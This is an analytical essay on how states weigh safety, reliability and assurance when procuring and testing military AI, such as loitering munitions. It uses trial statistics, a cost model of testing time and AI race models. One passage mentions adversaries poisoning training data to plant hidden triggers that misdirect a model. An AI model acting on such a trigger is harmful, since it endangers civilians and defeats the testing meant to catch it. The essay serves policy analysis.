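# How States Differ in the Weight They Give to Safety, Reliability and Assurance When Fielding Military AI

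## How militaries buy and test AI, and what safety, reliability and assurance mean

Military artificial intelligence is software that helps armed forces plan and conduct operations by doing work that used to need human judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in camera footage or ranking possible courses of action. Most of it now relies on machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples instead of writing out the rules by hand. Some of this software is built into weapons, and some runs decision-support systems, which give commanders information, options or recommendations, including on the use of force.

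A state that buys a military AI system has to decide how much evidence of safety and reliability it wants before fielding the system, which means giving it to units for use in operations. Gathering evidence takes money and time, but fielding a system without it raises the chance of a failure that kills the wrong people. States weigh these concerns differently. A state's safety sensitivity is how much delay, money or performance it will give up for a given reduction in expected harm from failure. Comparing states on this measure requires understanding how militaries buy AI and what tests can establish.

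### Six phases of procurement

Procurement is the process of stating a military need, contracting for a system, accepting it and reviewing the purchase. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides this process into six phases. National practice varies widely, and the phases often overlap or repeat for software.

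Suppose an army wants a small armed drone that recognises armoured vehicles through its camera and can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to its operator. Germany's current purchase of loitering munitions (drones that wait in the air for a target and dive into it) provides real figures for several of the steps in buying and testing such a weapon.

The army first assesses its operational requirements. It is not yet considering a particular drone, so the evidence at this stage is about what the army needs. Goussac and Boulanin want officials to show why the task requires AI and whether something simpler would work.

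The technical specification comes next and turns the need into numbers: how often the drone must hit its target, how often it may mistake a lorry for a tank, in what weather, and at what range. Later tests mostly check what is in the specification, so a requirement omitted at this stage may never be tested. The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, apparently expect an effective hit rate of at least 25% under combat conditions, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). That figure allows up to three in four drones to miss, and it doesn't cover what those drones hit instead.

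In the third phase, the buyer explores suppliers and invites offers, and most of the evidence comes from the makers. One remedy is to buy a few systems and try them. The Bundeswehr did this in April 2025 with drones from two German firms, Helsing and Stark, according to Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr’s 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions*.

Evaluation, negotiation and selection follow. At this stage the buyer's own testers, or an outside laboratory, check the makers' claims. They can only do this properly if they know what the system contains, so *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends contracts that require makers to disclose which components use AI. Lawyers are also involved by this point. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon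 in some or all circumstances. States outside the treaty have no such duty under it, and decision-support software may not count as a weapon.

The fifth phase is contract and delivery management. The contract sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove. In February 2026 the budget committee of the German parliament approved a first €540 million, split evenly between 4,300 of Helsing's HX-2 and 2,200 of Stark's Virtus, as Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports. Parliament also required the drones to pass qualification before the ministry could buy the series. By mid-November both types had struck hard targets with live warheads, but firm orders still covered only the munitions needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).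 Such trials show that a drone flies, dives and explodes where it should, but separate trials are needed to show whether recognition software can tell a tank from a tractor.

In the last phase, review, the buyer compares performance in service with the original requirement. For a learning system this phase never really ends, because the buyer must decide again whether to accept each retrained version. The early phases can also overlap. In November 2026 the German brigade in Lithuania was already trying loitering munitions in a two-sided exercise, as the Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) describes.

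Who can let a system through on less evidence depends on who set the requirement. The officials who wrote the specification can lower a number in it. Parliament imposed the German condition, so the defence ministry would have to go back to parliament to relax it. Whoever decides on fielding has the broadest discretion. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that decision from testing, which generates data, and from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. The fielding authority weighs the evaluators' judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule, and is usually outside the test organisation. A general or minister can therefore field a system even after testers report a shortfall. Goussac and Boulanin note that states under acute pressure may accept such trade-offs knowingly.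 States also differ in where the decision is made. The United States requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons, while Ukrainian units can order directly from a state-run online marketplace.

### Telling safety, reliability and assurance apart

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, for a stated time, under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable unintended harm to a military's own people, to civilians or to stability between states. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety and reliability, before and during use. People often confuse the three, which matters when comparing states because a government can demand a lot of one and little of another.

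A system can be reliable but unsafe. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson notes that a gun is equally reliable whether someone fires it in an empty desert or a crowded mall, though firing it in the mall is far more dangerous. She also cites the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. Virtually all the software-related accidents she has studied came from unsafe requirements, which the software followed as specified. The drone would have the same problem if its recogniser identified a certain truck chassis 99 times in 100, exactly as specified, but the local ambulance service drove trucks with that chassis.

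A system can also be unreliable but safe. In a thread titled *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list compares a program that works 99% of the time and kills on average 0.2 people per run with one that works 80% of the time and never harms anyone when it fails. A drone that aborts unless its recogniser is nearly certain would resemble the second program. It would seldom attack, so it would seldom hit a civilian vehicle. Whether that counts as safe depends on the job, because an interceptor that guards a barracks but holds fire nine times in ten leaves the people inside in danger.

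A system may work well and still lack assurance. Britain bought eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters, which Boeing delivered to specification in December 2001. They could not go on operations, chiefly because there was too little evidence that the avionics software met British defence standards (National Audit Office, *Battlefield Helicopters*, 2004). The contract had not required an analysis of the software against those standards, and the Ministry of Defence had not secured access to the source code. Although nobody had shown the aircraft to be unsafe, they sat in hangars for years, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) put the eventual cost above £422 million.

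The committee found that, with the Chinook Mk3s grounded, troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters, made more dangerous journeys by road, and relied for special operations on older Chinooks with a bolt-on night-flying package that made them harder to fly. In March 2007 the ministry switched to a quicker conversion, based on less detailed analysis than an investment of that size would usually get, according to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 Helicopters*. A strict standard of evidence for one aircraft had shifted risk to other vehicles and crews, and any assessment of how much a state values safety should count that risk too.

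The Chinook buyers needed what Richard and colleagues call an assurance case. It consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence bearing on those claims, and an argument for why results from a test range should hold in the field. Machine learning weakens the argument more than the other two parts.

### Why machine learning strains acceptance tests

Ordinary acceptance tests work because aircraft and missiles give the same outputs for the same inputs under the same conditions, so testers can draw general conclusions from a sample. A learned model generalises only as far as its training data allow, and its makers often cannot say where that limit is.

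The first problem is that conditions in the field may differ from those in the training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) points out that a model trained without data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in freezing weather. Smaller changes, such as dirt on a lens or an update to the sensor's software, matter as well. Worse, models cannot reliably detect that an input lies outside their training data, so the drone may give no warning before it errs. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) describes a target recogniser that works very well in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage. Such a system could pass a field demonstration and score highly on the standard American scale of technological maturity.

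Engineers can usually trace and correct a fault in a conventional part, but they often cannot do this with a neural network. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that if a test reveals a wrong answer, nobody can adjust the parameters to remove only that error, because nobody knows where in the network it arose. Engineers can retrain the network, but its behaviour may also change elsewhere, and the earlier test results apply to the previous version.

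Updates make this routine. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects them within "hours and days", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He has suggested qualifying people to test AI inside combat units, since a central test range cannot keep up in a war. He thinks militaries cannot skip the updates, because a stale model can be worse than none. Richard and colleagues identify a further difficulty with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools and stored memory. An agent's memory can change its behaviour while its version number stays the same and nothing triggers a retest.

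Opponents also adapt. They can use camouflage, or poison the training data so that a hidden trigger misdirects the model during a mission, and the National Academies committee considers it intractable to test for every possible trigger. They can also counter a weapon without touching its software. Russia's Lancet and Molniya strike drones were for a long time among its most effective tactical weapons. In the week to 4 November 2026, Ukraine's general staff counted 7,947 of them and reported stopping 7,225, almost 91%, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). These figures come from one side in the war, but if they are even roughly right, an old trial report that describes the Lancet accurately could still be badly wrong about its chance of reaching a target.

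### How many trials are enough

Suppose a drone fails on a fraction p of its missions. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A buyer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs that chance to be no more than 5%; otherwise a drone that fails at rate p would pass too often by luck. Solving (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05 gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

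| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, no failures allowed | Trials needed, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Making the limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many trials. This quickly becomes impractical for a weapon that destroys itself. Ruling out a 0.1% failure rate by live firing would use up more than all 2,200 Virtus drones in Germany's first order. Even 299 firings would cost about €37 million, at the roughly €123,000 per drone implied by that order. Good products can also fail the test. A drone model with a true failure rate of 5%, well inside a 10% limit, has only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure.

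The number of trials needed depends on what counts as a failure. An army may accept frequent misses but still want strikes on ambulances to be rarer than one in a thousand, so testing that safety requirement can take a hundred times as many trials as testing reliability. Trials planned only to establish a hit rate will therefore provide very little evidence about the risk of hitting ambulances.

These figures are also a best case, because they assume independent trials drawn from the conditions of actual use. Suppose testers fly 300 sorties, ten a day for thirty days, and sorties on the same day share light, wind and target layout, giving a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes. The usual statistical correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.2, so the sorties provide as much information as about 107 independent trials. If there are no failures, testers can then rule out failure rates above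 roughly 2.8%, compared with 1% if all 300 sorties were independent.

Unrepresentative trials can also mislead. If all 299 flights took place in clear weather, but one real mission in five meets fog and the drone fails in 30% of those, the overall failure rate is at least 6% even though no trial failed. More clear-weather flights would not reveal this. An enemy will also look for conditions such as fog, so p on the battlefield depends partly on the enemy's choices. Strictly speaking, retraining resets the trial count to zero, so a team that updates its model weekly would need 299 new trials a week to support a 1% claim by trials alone. It can count older results only if it has a good argument that they still apply.

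Simulation is the obvious way to run large numbers of test sorties at low cost, and Browne and Bailey expect that some systems will need thousands of them. But good results in a simulator may not carry over to real flight. Dogfighting software from DARPA, the American defence research agency, easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. When engineers put it in a real aircraft, with a test pilot aboard who could disable it, the pilot often switched it off because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited the engineers in simulation. A simulated sortie counts towards the 2,995 only to the extent that testers have used live flights to show that the simulator matches real flying conditions.

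## What it means for one state to be more sensitive to safety than another

How many trials a state runs depends on what it expects to lose by waiting as well as how much it minds a failure. An army that needs a drone next month will test it less than one that needs it in three years, even if both care equally about not hitting ambulances.

A state's sensitivity to safety is how much delay, money or performance it will give up for a given reduction in expected harm, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. To compare states fairly, we have to measure a delay by how much it harms the state that waits, rather than by its length. Suppose a state at peace will accept a month's delay in fielding an air defence system to prevent one expected death, and a state under bombardment will accept only a week. The week may harm the second state more than the month harms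 the first. In that case the second state gives up more for the same reduction in expected harm, so it is more sensitive to safety.

Published principles don't reveal this rate, because a government can sincerely endorse rigorous testing whether it has two weeks or two years in mind. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, observe that the United States, Britain, India and China affirm broadly similar ideas about military AI, although China's are more generic. They expect the four to apply those ideas quite differently because the countries' politics, histories and international commitments differ. This is plausible, but they offer no measurement to support it.

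### A simple model of when to stop testing

Suppose a system has a probability p0 of failing badly in service if a state fields it untested. Testers find faults and the maker fixes them, so after t months of testing the probability has fallen to p0·e^(−kt). The constant k measures how much each month of testing achieves. A failure would cause a loss L, and the state gives that loss a weight w. Each month without the system costs the state d. It chooses the t that minimises its total cost:

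total cost = w·L·p0·e^(−kt) + d·t

More testing shrinks the harm term and raises the delay term. The total is lowest at the point where a little more testing would save exactly as much as it costs:

t* = (1/k) · ln(k·w·L·p0 / d)

If this comes out negative, the state doesn't test at all, because even the first day costs more than it saves.

In an invented example, p0 = 0.2, k = 0.5, L = 100, w = 1 and d = 1. One unit is what this state loses in a month of waiting, so a failure is as bad for it as 100 months without the system. Expected harm starts at 20 units. The first month of testing cuts it to 12.1, saving almost 8 units for the 1 lost by waiting. Each month removes about 39% of the remaining risk, so later months save less. The fifth month saves 1.07 units, slightly more than the state loses by waiting, and the sixth saves only 0.65. The best stopping point is 4.6 months, when the failure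 probability has fallen from 20% to 2%.

Suppose the state goes to war and d rises to 8. A full first month of testing would save slightly less than 8 units, so it is no longer worthwhile. The state stops testing after about two weeks (0.45 months) and fields the system with a 16% chance of failure.

Another state is at peace, so d is still 1, but it gives harm only an eighth of the weight (w = 1/8). For this state, the first month of testing brings a benefit of 0.98 units and a loss of 1. It too stops testing after 0.45 months and fields the system at 16%. An observer could not distinguish the two states by their days of testing or the accidents that followed.

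The model leaves out a good deal, including a state's options to refuse to buy the system, restrict how units use it, or withdraw it later, and the possibility that testing may never remove some faults. But the difficulty doesn't depend on the exponential curve. If a state minds both harm and delay twice as much, every option becomes twice as bad and the best option stays the same. How a state trades harm against time therefore reveals only the ratio of w to d.

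### Other reasons to test for only two weeks

An observer could mistake several circumstances, such as having much to lose from delay, for a low weight on harm. Each row below changes only one number in the example.

| What changes | Months of testing | Failure probability the state expects when it fields |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 | 2% |
| Delay costs eight times as much (d = 8) | 0.45 | 16% |
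| The state gives harm an eighth of the weight (w = 1/8) | 0.45 | 16% |
| The state counts only an eighth of the harm (L = 12.5) | 0.45 | 16% |
| The state thinks the untested system has a 2.5% chance of failing (p0 = 0.025) | 0.45 | 2% |
| Each month of testing achieves about a tenth as much (k = 0.0512) | 0.46 | 19.5% |

Delay may itself cause deaths. When Britain kept its Chinook Mk3 helicopters grounded, troops in Afghanistan made more dangerous journeys by road. A government that rushes a mediocre drone jammer to soldiers under daily attack may value life as highly as one that tests it for a year first.

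An optimistic state fields its system just as early. It believes the failure rate starts at 2.5% and stops testing when it thinks the rate has fallen to 2%, the same threshold the baseline state uses. If the rate actually started at 20%, it is still 16% when testing stops. Accident data from other countries would correct this state's estimate and lengthen its testing by about four months. The same data would not affect the state at war or the state that gives harm little weight, because both already have the right figure.

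The formula could help identify the optimist. The risk that a state believes it is accepting at the moment of fielding is d/(k·w·L), which doesn't contain p0. A written risk assessment from that moment would show 2% for the optimist, but 16% for both the state that gives harm little weight and the state at war. A reader therefore couldn't tell from a 16% figure whether a state was in a hurry or gave harm little weight.

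States also disagree about whose harm to count in L. If a state's own soldiers would suffer an eighth of the expected loss and foreign civilians the rest, a government that counts only its soldiers uses L = 12.5 instead of 100. It may still take great care to protect those soldiers. One could say that this government is less sensitive to safety or that it counts fewer victims, and the calculation can't show which description is right. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of harm (to a military's own people, to civilians, to stability between states) avoids having to choose.

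Some evidence suggests that these lists differ. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises what participants said at five regional consultations on military AI that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) facilitated in 2025. Many African states focused on armed groups acquiring the technology, while some states in West Asia and the Middle East worried about nuclear stability. Several governments, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, objected to counting greater lethality as a benefit. Others thought that a responsible state has to pursue military AI, given how states now fight.

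An official document can mix several of these explanations. In January 2026 the American Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, came close to publishing its exchange rate between delay and harm. It told senior leaders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (alignment means that an AI system does what people intend). The department gave several reasons for its hurry. It called military AI a race, which implies a high d. It described the newest commercial models as more robust every day, which implies a low p0. It also wanted operators to use systems early and report back within days, so it presumably expects to learn from use much of what others learn from tests. The department could believe all of this and still mind failures as much as before.

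Other passages are just as hard to interpret. The department wanted staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", which amounts to using a wartime value of d regardless of its actual value. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said the department now treats barriers in test and evaluation as operational risks. In that remark, he treats testing as a source of delay and doesn't mention the harm it prevents. Either a lower w or a higher d could explain these statements.

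According to the memo, the department also wants vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and intends to make this a primary criterion when it buys models. A fixed deadline like this can hide even the ratio. In the example, states that would prefer 2 and 4.6 months of testing would both stop after one month, each with a failure probability of about 12%.

### Buyers who cannot check what they are sold

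In the model, lower testing capacity can either lengthen the best testing time or reduce it to zero, even when the weight on harm stays at 1. Suppose k falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so that each month of testing removes about 10% of the remaining risk instead of 39%. The best testing time rises to 6.9 months, and the state still fields a system with a 10% chance of failure. If k falls further, to 0.05, the best testing time is zero, because the reduction in risk no longer justifies the delay. A state that tests for a long time may therefore have weak laboratories, and a state that skips testing may have found that its tests remove too little risk.

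Many governments say they have little capacity to test military AI. Most of the states in UNIDIR's consultations expected to buy it from abroad instead of developing it, according to Afina. Many participants said they lacked the people, money and digital infrastructure to manage the risks, and some doubted their ability to procure such systems responsibly. They worried that foreign systems might not suit local conditions, and wanted to know what data suppliers had used to train and test them. Many also wanted suppliers to hand over all maintenance, including retraining, though most of these participants admitted that they lacked the staff and skills to do it.

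Participants often linked dependence on foreign technology to difficulty in enforcing legal and ethical standards, particularly where a buyer had little leverage over a proprietary system or could not see much of how it worked. A shortage of experts lowers k directly. Secrecy does too, because testers who see only a system's outputs learn less from each trial. Britain, for example, lacked the source code for the Chinook Mk3. If the buyer has little leverage, even excellent testers may find a fault and fail to get the supplier to fix it. Participants also worried that, without clear terms on liability after the sale, buyers in the Global South might have no legal recourse against a foreign supplier.

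All this is testimony, which Afina mostly reports by region without naming the governments. A government that wants technical aid, or an excuse for lax standards, has a reason to say it lacks capacity. But participants at the accompanying expert round tables also asked for testing that states run or at least approve, and for an international guideline on what to demand from suppliers. A government looking only for an excuse would have little use for either. The consultations make it credible that weak capacity is widespread, but they can't show how much of any one state's conduct it explains.

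In their study of procurement, Goussac and Boulanin similarly argue that buyers need their own experts or trusted outside evaluators, because a buyer can demand assurances from a supplier without being able to verify them. A buyer that can't verify them may end up adopting the supplier's figure for p0, and suppliers have a strong incentive to quote a low one. Scarce skills, commercial secrecy and the opacity of machine learning all make verification harder. Some suppliers also sell AI as a service and keep updating it, usually through the cloud, so the buyer depends on them for as long as it uses the system.

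Some states are trying to raise k. In November 2025, for example, Britain's Defence AI Centre launched the AI Model Arena, a pilot developed with the British company Advai. The pilot scores models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

Goussac and Boulanin write that when a system is hard to assess with the usual tests, buyers can either wait until it meets existing standards or revise the standards. A revision might introduce a measure that catches more faults, so that each month of testing achieves more, or it might only lower the pass mark, in which case the state is accepting more harm. Outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened, because a ministry could announce either as an update to its standards for the age of AI.

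Wealthy states can also depend on outside suppliers. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that the United States did not design the AI it relies on, cannot replicate it and cannot easily walk away from it. Under the memorandum, agencies are to test models in-house and build a dedicated test range. Contracts must bar suppliers from disabling or materially changing a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval, and agencies should use several rival suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. Probably few of the governments at UNIDIR's consultations could obtain such terms.

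Suppliers can also have their own preferences. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, as Nguyen recounts. A buyer with no other vendor might have accepted the limits, and an outsider might then have mistaken the supplier's restraint for the state's own.

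### Comparisons that could separate weight from circumstance

Time is the main source of confusion, so one good way to compare states is to offer them a safety measure that costs money but causes no delay. The state at war (w = 1, d = 8) and the state at peace that gives harm an eighth of the weight (w = 1/8, d = 1) test for the same number of months. Suppose each is about to field a system with a 16% chance of failure, and a manufacturer offers a device that halves this to 8% without delay, for the equivalent of 5 units. The device is worth 1 × 100 × 0.08, or 8 units, to the state at war, so it buys. It is worth only 1 unit to the state at peace, so that state declines.

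One sign of a state's sensitivity to safety might be whether it buys a second sensor, or a fuse that disarms a munition after a miss, when the maker could fit it without delaying delivery. A state may still decline because it has no money to spare, so it would help to compare what it spends on protecting people in other ways, such as adding armour to its vehicles.

Another comparison is between allies that buy the same system to meet the same threat. If they share test results and agree on whose harm counts, p0, k, L and d should be roughly equal, and any remaining gap in testing time comes from w. In the example, a gap of 4.2 months would mean that one ally gives harm eight times the weight the other does. But it is hard to find two allies that lose equally from delay. A country on the enemy's border and one a thousand kilometres behind it may face very different losses from waiting, even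 if they own identical drones.

Comparing one state with itself over time avoids some of these problems. When a war ends, as it might with a lasting ceasefire in Ukraine, delay does less damage. If an army then returns to its old testing times, the war probably explains its earlier haste. If it still tests for only two weeks, it may give less weight to harm than it once did, but it may also have lost its testers or come to trust experience in the field. Telling these explanations apart would require other evidence.

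To isolate the effect of capacity, an ally could lend a state a test range, or a supplier could open its test records to a buyer. In the model, raising k from 0.05 to 0.1 takes a state from no testing to 6.9 months of testing with no change in its values. A state that turns down free help with testing, or accepts it and fields on the old schedule, can less credibly blame a lack of capacity. However, a government may refuse help to keep its weapons secret, even from friendly outsiders.

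Researchers can also describe hypothetical systems to officials, fix the urgency, failure rates and victims, and ask which system they would field. Researchers can never hold as many factors constant when they study purchases and accidents, but those are real events.

### Whether a state has one sensitivity at all

So far the state has been a single decision-maker with one value of w. Such a state should still vary its testing a great deal from system to system. With w and d at their baseline values, the model gives no testing for a system whose failure would cause a loss of 10 units, and 13.8 months for one whose failure would cause a loss of 10,000. Participants in a UNIDIR exercise favoured different safeguards for jammers, surveillance swarms and decision-support systems, but differences like these don't alone refute the idea of a single weight. Stronger evidence of inconsistency would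 be an army that tests its logistics software for a year and its targeting software for a week, when the two are about equally urgent and equally easy to test.

Differences between offices are a more serious problem. A safety office might have w = 1 and an operations staff w = 1/8, with both facing d = 1. If both must approve a system before units receive it, the safety office withholds approval for 4.6 months. If either can release the system alone, the operations staff does so after 0.45 months. A change in approval rules can therefore change a state's delay about tenfold, even if no one's values change.

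The American department made a change of this kind in January, when a memo set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, as the Department of War explains. The board can now waive the department's own testing rules, though not those that Congress wrote into law. The German parliament kept control similar to that of Congress when it made qualification a condition of buying its loitering munitions.

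Ministries of the same government can also disagree. Afina reports that some states told UNIDIR that separate invitations to different ministries had caused internal tension, and that some had no ministry clearly responsible for military AI. Many participants felt that discussions had left out the defence sector, and a few thought certain topics should be left to defence officials alone. A diplomat who endorses a declaration on responsible AI may never meet the officer who decides whether to accept the next drone, so the declaration may be a poor guide to that officer's decision.

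There is less evidence on armed services. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is subordinate to the Pentagon's, and in it the air force secretary, Troy Meink, asks leaders to dismantle barriers, much as Hegseth does. Goussac and Boulanin note that each command and component organisation of Britain's defence ministry has its own senior officer for responsible AI. These arrangements could allow services to apply different rates, but they don't show that any service does.

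A government may also change its emphasis within months. Nguyen reads the June memorandum as treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements, which differs considerably from Hegseth's position in January. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, and his main doubt is whether this White House will carry out what it has written. An analyst's score would depend on which text was used, since the January text suggests a state in a hurry and the June text a fairly careful one.

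It seems better to treat a state's sensitivity to safety as a set of trade-off rates, and to specify which one a comparison concerns. The claim that Britain is more sensitive to safety than France is too general to test, but one could test whether the British army would accept a longer delay than the French army to halve the chance that a loitering munition hits civilians, provided it was clear who in each country made the final decision on fielding.

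## Does rivalry push states to field AI sooner?

Even in peacetime, a state can lose by waiting if a rival might field a similar system first. With each month of testing, it gives up part of what it would gain by being ahead. In the earlier example, doubling the loss from each month of delay from d = 1 to d = 2 shortens testing from 4.6 months to 3.2 and raises the failure probability at fielding from 2% to 4%, even though the state gives harm the same weight.

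According to the usual argument about rivalry, a state gains an advantage by fielding military AI before its rival. Testing takes time, so a state that tests more is less likely to be first. Neither state can see how carefully the other tests, so neither can count on the other's restraint. Both therefore cut their testing, so neither gets ahead.

Suppose a state gains 10 by fielding first and its rival loses 10, while a state that skips a round of tests loses 6 in expected failures. If both test, both get 0. If only one skips, it fields first and gets 4, while the other loses 10. If both skip, neither gets ahead and both lose 6. Each state does better by skipping, whether or not the other skips, though both would prefer that both tested. If the expected loss from failures were 12 instead of 6, each would do better by testing. So the argument that rivalry pushes states to field AI sooner works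 only when the gain from fielding first is large compared with the expected harm from skipping tests.

If the two states could watch each other's tests, they could agree that each will test for as long as the other does. Each would still be tempted to skip testing, since a state that saw its rival testing would get 4 by skipping and 0 by testing.

### What the race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically, though for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI rather than armies buying drones. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

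A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats a fully careful team, however skilled the careful team is. At µ = 10, recklessness rarely decides the race.

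Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s·e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains ε·s·e/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

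s = µ / (e·n)

If this exceeds 1, teams take full precautions. Adding rivals makes every team less careful, because each is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own recklessness.

When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the bigger risks. When every team knows every capability, the size of the leader's advantage determines the danger. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, because at that level the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting further. A leader far enough ahead takes no risk at all. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

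| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rivals, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 rivals, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 rivals, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 rivals, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity always lowers the risk. More rivals usually raise it, but they can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At µ = 10 and e = 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to come first among five. Having no information about any team's capability, including one's own, is always at least as safe as having some, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capability or only their own depends on enmity and µ.

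In that model the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability:

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The parameter m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 98% at m = 20. At low m, cutting safety adds very little to a state's chance of winning, so states mostly don't do it.

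This changes the result about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or race harder if they find they are close. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness was more dangerous than secrecy only when m was above about 6. They also found that risk rises if the eventual loser runs dangerous tests during the race, because each state then benefits less from its own care.

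The historical examples are less convincing as evidence about testing. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This shows that a false belief about a rival can speed up a weapons programme, but not that American engineers tested each missile less.

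In both models, states choose once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits may learn enough for the technology to be safe.

Here a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is somewhat behind, hates its rival and has a usable weapon may gamble on fielding it now. If it catches up, it has less reason to gamble, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A state that is far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, waits, so the danger rises as it catches up. With three or more states the pattern is similar, though two leaders and one laggard can sometimes be the safest arrangement.

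Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In their low-enmity example, both states can hold off on using the most powerful version until they have mastered it if each use carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If that chance is below about 17%, both always use it. Cutting the risk per use from 21% to 16% in this example would raise the overall chance of disaster from roughly 4% to 17%. Larger cuts would eventually bring the overall chance down again.

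It is hard to say where military AI falls in these models. Nobody knows m or e for the United States and China, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say decisiveness is hard to quantify. The models also assume a single large prize and, in their basic versions, a disaster that harms every racer. A recogniser that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier does not harm every racer, and armies buy thousands of such systems over many years without anyone winning outright. Stafford and colleagues also tested the case where a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and their main results held. I would take only the direction of the pressure from the models, and even that can change with the gap between rivals.

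### Why a military might test anyway

In all three models, more safety means less performance. This is often untrue of reliability. Drones that miss their targets and jammers that fail can lose battles, so an army has a selfish reason to find those faults before the enemy does. Some testing therefore improves a state's position in a race.

An army has a weaker selfish reason to measure how often a drone hits civilians than how often it hits its target. Rivalry is therefore likely to reduce safety testing more than reliability testing, especially when the civilians at risk are foreign. A state racing to field a drone could keep measuring hit rates but stop running the much larger trials needed to show that the drone rarely strikes ambulances.

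Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, accepts that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment and often put up with extra weight and bulk to get it. But he doubts that this is enough, because militaries also tolerate accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly 32% of all deaths in the forces.

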